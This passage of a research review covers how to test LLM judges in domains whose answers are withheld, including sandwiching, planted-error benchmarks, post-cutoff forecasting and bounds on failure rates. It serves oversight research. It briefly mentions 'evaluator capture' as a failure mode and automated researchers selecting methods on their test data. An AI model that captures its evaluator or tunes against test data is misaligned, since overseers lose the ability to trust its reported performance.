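|---|---|---|
| Default | 71% | 29% |
| Strict | 3% | 91% |

The test set had about 400 failures among 4,500 trajectories. At the default setting, the predictor would flag about 970 trajectories, and roughly 690 of those would be false alarms. At the strict setting, it would flag about 11 and miss nearly all the failures. Its AUROC of 0.88 was measured on the ordinary split, and it would probably perform worse on a kind of task it had not seen.

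Even the result for unseen tasks is likely to be too favourable. Shehata and Li built the 531 categories from all three kinds of task before setting one aside, so the categories already reflected the test data. The language model that assigned the labels also had access to the judge's response, its scores and whether the final answer was correct. One category is "evaluator capture", the researchers' name for the failure they were trying to predict. In a new domain, a developer would not know whether the final answers were correct, so they could not build the categories this way.

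## Testing a judge on domains whose answers are withheld

To measure a judge's accuracy in a new domain, a developer has to know which outputs in that domain are good. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for AI agents trained on an easier task in the hope that their skill carries over to a harder one. They see two ways to solve it, either by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or by finding better ways to evaluate the hard task.

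Until one of these succeeds, a developer can imitate the situation in a domain where someone knows the answers, by withholding them from the judge and its supervisors and using them only for scoring.

### Leaving out whole domains

The simplest imitation needs labelled data from several domains:

1. Set one domain aside before making any decisions about the judge.
2. Train the judge on the others, and use only those to choose its prompt and settings.
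3. Score the judge on the domain set aside.
4. Start again with a different domain left out.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used this design to test a jury of LLM judges, in which a statistical model learned to predict how reliable each judge would be. The researchers trained the system on two collections of questions and tested it on a third, in all three combinations. Each time, it did better than a fixed jury or any single judge. These results are encouraging, but they cover only three collections, all of which involve answering questions. The same design also showed that judges trained on management research transferred poorly.

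The labels can also come from measured results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small judges on 11,488 pairs of research ideas, labelled by which idea scored better on a benchmark. The paper reports some transfer to benchmarks outside language processing and to datasets that other researchers built.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Shehata and Li, for example, built their categories of failure from all three kinds of task before leaving one out. Even a careful test excludes the domain only from the judge's training, but the underlying language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about it, as with the code judges.

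### Tasks that only experts can judge

Ajeya Cotra proposed a different design in 2021, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model on a task they can't do reliably, without help from the experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. One set, MMLU, consists of exam questions, many of them specialised. The other, QuALITY, consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

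| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. But when the four people's combined vote on an MMLU question reached maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in a domain without known answers.

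Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and suggested that part of the gain may have come simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. In their own study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions chosen to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. Participants were right 71% of the time after consulting a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

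The design can also show whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. In one of their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues asked participants about an aspect of the topic that had not been debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant.

Most professional work is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software requirements. A non-expert user guides a model, and an expert evaluator joins only at the end.

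To test a learned judge this way, a developer would train it on the non-experts' labels and have experts check its verdicts. This test works only in domains where experts are reliable. The experts' knowledge is then probably in the model's training text too, so the judge may only have to use knowledge it already has. In frontier work, such knowledge may not exist.

### Research finished after the training data ends

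A model can't have read a result published after its training data ends. Researchers can therefore show a judge two ideas from a recent paper, ask which worked better, and compare its verdict with the published result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more results are available for such tests when the judge is an older model.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested models' predictions on 1,585 pairs of research ideas. At least one idea in each pair was published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for papers. The researchers' own system reached 63.6% accuracy in a test of how well it generalised.

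A model may have been trained on material from after its stated cutoff date. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that the date usually applies to pretraining, and that developers don't guarantee that later training used nothing more recent.

What the researchers treat as the right answer also matters. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 624 exercises covering 52 topics. Each exercise gave a model the literature on a topic up to a certain date and asked for up to five ideas. LLM judges then checked whether later papers had pursued them. But a match shows only that the model anticipated what researchers would do. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a similar benchmark, warns that matching a community's choices doesn't measure scientific merit.

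Published results also overrepresent successes, because researchers rarely write up ideas that failed. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by generating new results. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, predicted which would succeed and ranked them. A separate system then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. This is possible only when experiments are cheap and quick. No backdated test can cover claims about the distant future, or about systems that would be unsafe to test, because the results won't be available in time.

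### Planted errors

Researchers can also create the right answer themselves, by damaging sound work in a known way. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, did this with experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers:

1. A language model extracts the details of one experiment and writes them up as a proposal of about 1,000 words.
2. It plans a single flaw that would undermine the experiment, such as an unfair comparison, and edits a copy of the proposal to include it. The typical edit changes 2% of the text.
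3. Automatic checks confirm that the original matches the paper and that nothing else reveals which version is flawed.
4. The judge reads both versions, in both orders, and picks the sounder one.

The researchers removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, which left 1,858. Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both orders for 77.9% of these pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it was more specific or followed common practice.

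A real proposal doesn't come with an undamaged copy, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each version separately. All of them did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when they compared the two versions. Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the test. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from these reviews that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and consequential. Among the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, the figure was 66%. All three models failed 290 pairs in the full benchmark, so about 100 of those pairs may not show a failure of judgement.

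Instructions also affect the results. On a harder subset of the pairs, models did better when researchers told them that one version contained a flaw, a hint nobody can give in real use. *ProReviewer* (2026) had AI systems write ordinary reviews of 115 papers, each with one planted error. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In *FLAWS*, models were asked to find errors, and GPT-5's ten best guesses included the planted one in 39.1% of 713 cases.

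Newer systems find more errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. The best system caught 71.6% of them, and six models together caught 83.3%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as the removal of a statement that a paper's authors had reported every measure they took.

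A system can also catch many errors by making many comments. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 of Litvak's errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were justified.

No one knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak suggests using the catch rate to estimate how common each type of natural error is. If a judge catches 40% of the planted errors of one type and finds eight natural ones, there are probably about 20 natural errors of that type. The estimate assumes that all eight are genuine, and it fails for any type that the judge never catches.

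Planted errors are also limited to mistakes that a person or model thought of. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version: one team has an agent hide errors across a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. Even then, the errors may differ from those that arise when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### What eight successes would show

Suppose a developer leaves out eight domains in turn and the judge passes in all of them. If the judge fails in a share *f* of all such domains, the chance of eight passes is (1 − *f*)^8. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

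f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

The judge could therefore still fail in up to 31% of domains. The bound falls slowly as the number of domains grows:

| Domains left out, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Adding more pairs within each domain makes each pass more certain but does not lower this bound. One failure among the eight domains would raise the bound to 47%. Closely related domains provide less evidence than the table suggests, because a judge that passes in sociology will probably pass in social psychology for the same reasons.

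The calculation also assumes that the new domain resembles a random draw from the same pool as the eight. Frontier work is unlikely to meet that assumption, because developers most need the judge in domains where nobody knows the answers, and they can't test it there. If the judge works in the 90 domains that have known answers but fails in the 10 that don't, a developer could test all 90 without seeing a failure.

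Frontier outputs are also newer than the judge's training data and often come from stronger models, which makes the problem worse. A domain may lack known answers for reasons that also make it hard to judge, such as results that take years or work that relies on unfamiliar concepts. The choice of test domains also strongly affects the measured failure rate, as with the deliberately difficult shifts in GENIES.

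### A procedure before deployment

A developer can combine these designs into a procedure. The combination is a proposal, though some evidence supports several of its steps. Suppose a company has an AI system that proposes ways to slow battery ageing, and wants to rank the proposals with a judge trained on other fields.

The company should first state exactly what it expects of the judge, in terms specific enough to test. It might claim that, given two battery research proposals by its current model, the judge picks the one that works better at least 70% of the time. A claim like "the judge understands battery research" is too vague to test. The claim should also name the model, because judges tend to do worse on stronger models' answers.

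Next, the company should ask what is most likely to make the judge fail, and choose left-out domains that share that feature. Battery ageing takes years to measure, so fields with slow results are better tests than fields that merely sound similar. The company could also delete the test temperature from some proposals to see whether the judge notices. Litvak's results support this, since his first set of errors was too easy and deletions made the set harder. But it is uncertain whether developers can identify the right feature in advance. Similarity between subjects was a poor guide to where the judges trained on management research would do well.

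The company should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, it can keep adjusting the judge or the mark until the judge passes, much as Anthropic's automated researchers selected methods on their test data. The company also has to allow for chance when it sets the mark. With 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the judge's true accuracy could be below 70%.

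If a simple rule does better than random guessing, a judge should have to beat that rule. In Kanke's study, an agent's first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that model auditors valued most. However, Kanke could not show that these first choices were better than choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first.

### Limiting the judge and checking it later

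Even a judge that passes should make only decisions that people can easily correct. The company could let it decide which proposals the battery experts read first, but should not let it reject proposals or train the model that writes them. Some evidence supports this limit, since judges trained on easy mathematics were more useful for choosing among solutions than for training a model on hard problems.

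The company could also let the judge abstain. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested this on A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users. When the judge gave a verdict on only half of the cases, its agreement with the real outcomes had a kappa of 0.31, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.56. In a new domain, the company would need labels to check that the judge abstains on the right cases.

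The next safeguard is to compare the judge with a small sample of expert verdicts from the new domain. A sample this small can reveal that a judge is very poor, but it can't confirm that a judge is good. If the judge agrees with the experts on 40 of 50 pairs, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, with a range of 54 to 80%. The experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time, so their verdicts were a weak standard for testing the judge.

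Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. In the A/B study, 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the outcomes of 50 tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. A judge that matched these experts would also have been wrong about half the time. The company should therefore check its experts on a few older battery results they haven't seen.

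The last step is to score the judge again when real outcomes arrive. To do this, the company has to try some proposals the judge ranked low. If it tries only the top 20 out of 100 and 12 succeed, it can't tell whether the other 80 would have done just as well. Adding ten chosen at random from those 80 would give a rough answer. The A/B study and Kanke's experiments show that this is feasible when results come quickly. For batteries, the company would have to keep the judge's original verdicts for years, and by then it will probably be using a different judge.

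### Tests by laboratories and public institutes

Anthropic has published tests of two of these kinds, the 2022 sandwiching experiment and *Tampered ML*, which it produced with its fellows programme and a researcher at the University of Toronto. Ebadian and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not a certificate of reliability. They also consider its results optimistic, because real proposals can have several interacting flaws and some design choices can't be settled from a written proposal alone.

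The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far contributed more to methods. Its *Science of Evaluations* page lists a July 2025 statistical framework for assessing how reliable LLM graders are. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, AISI asks researchers to build a test for reward models that judge research advice. It wants evidence that scores on this test don't simply rise with computing power and training on verifiable tasks.
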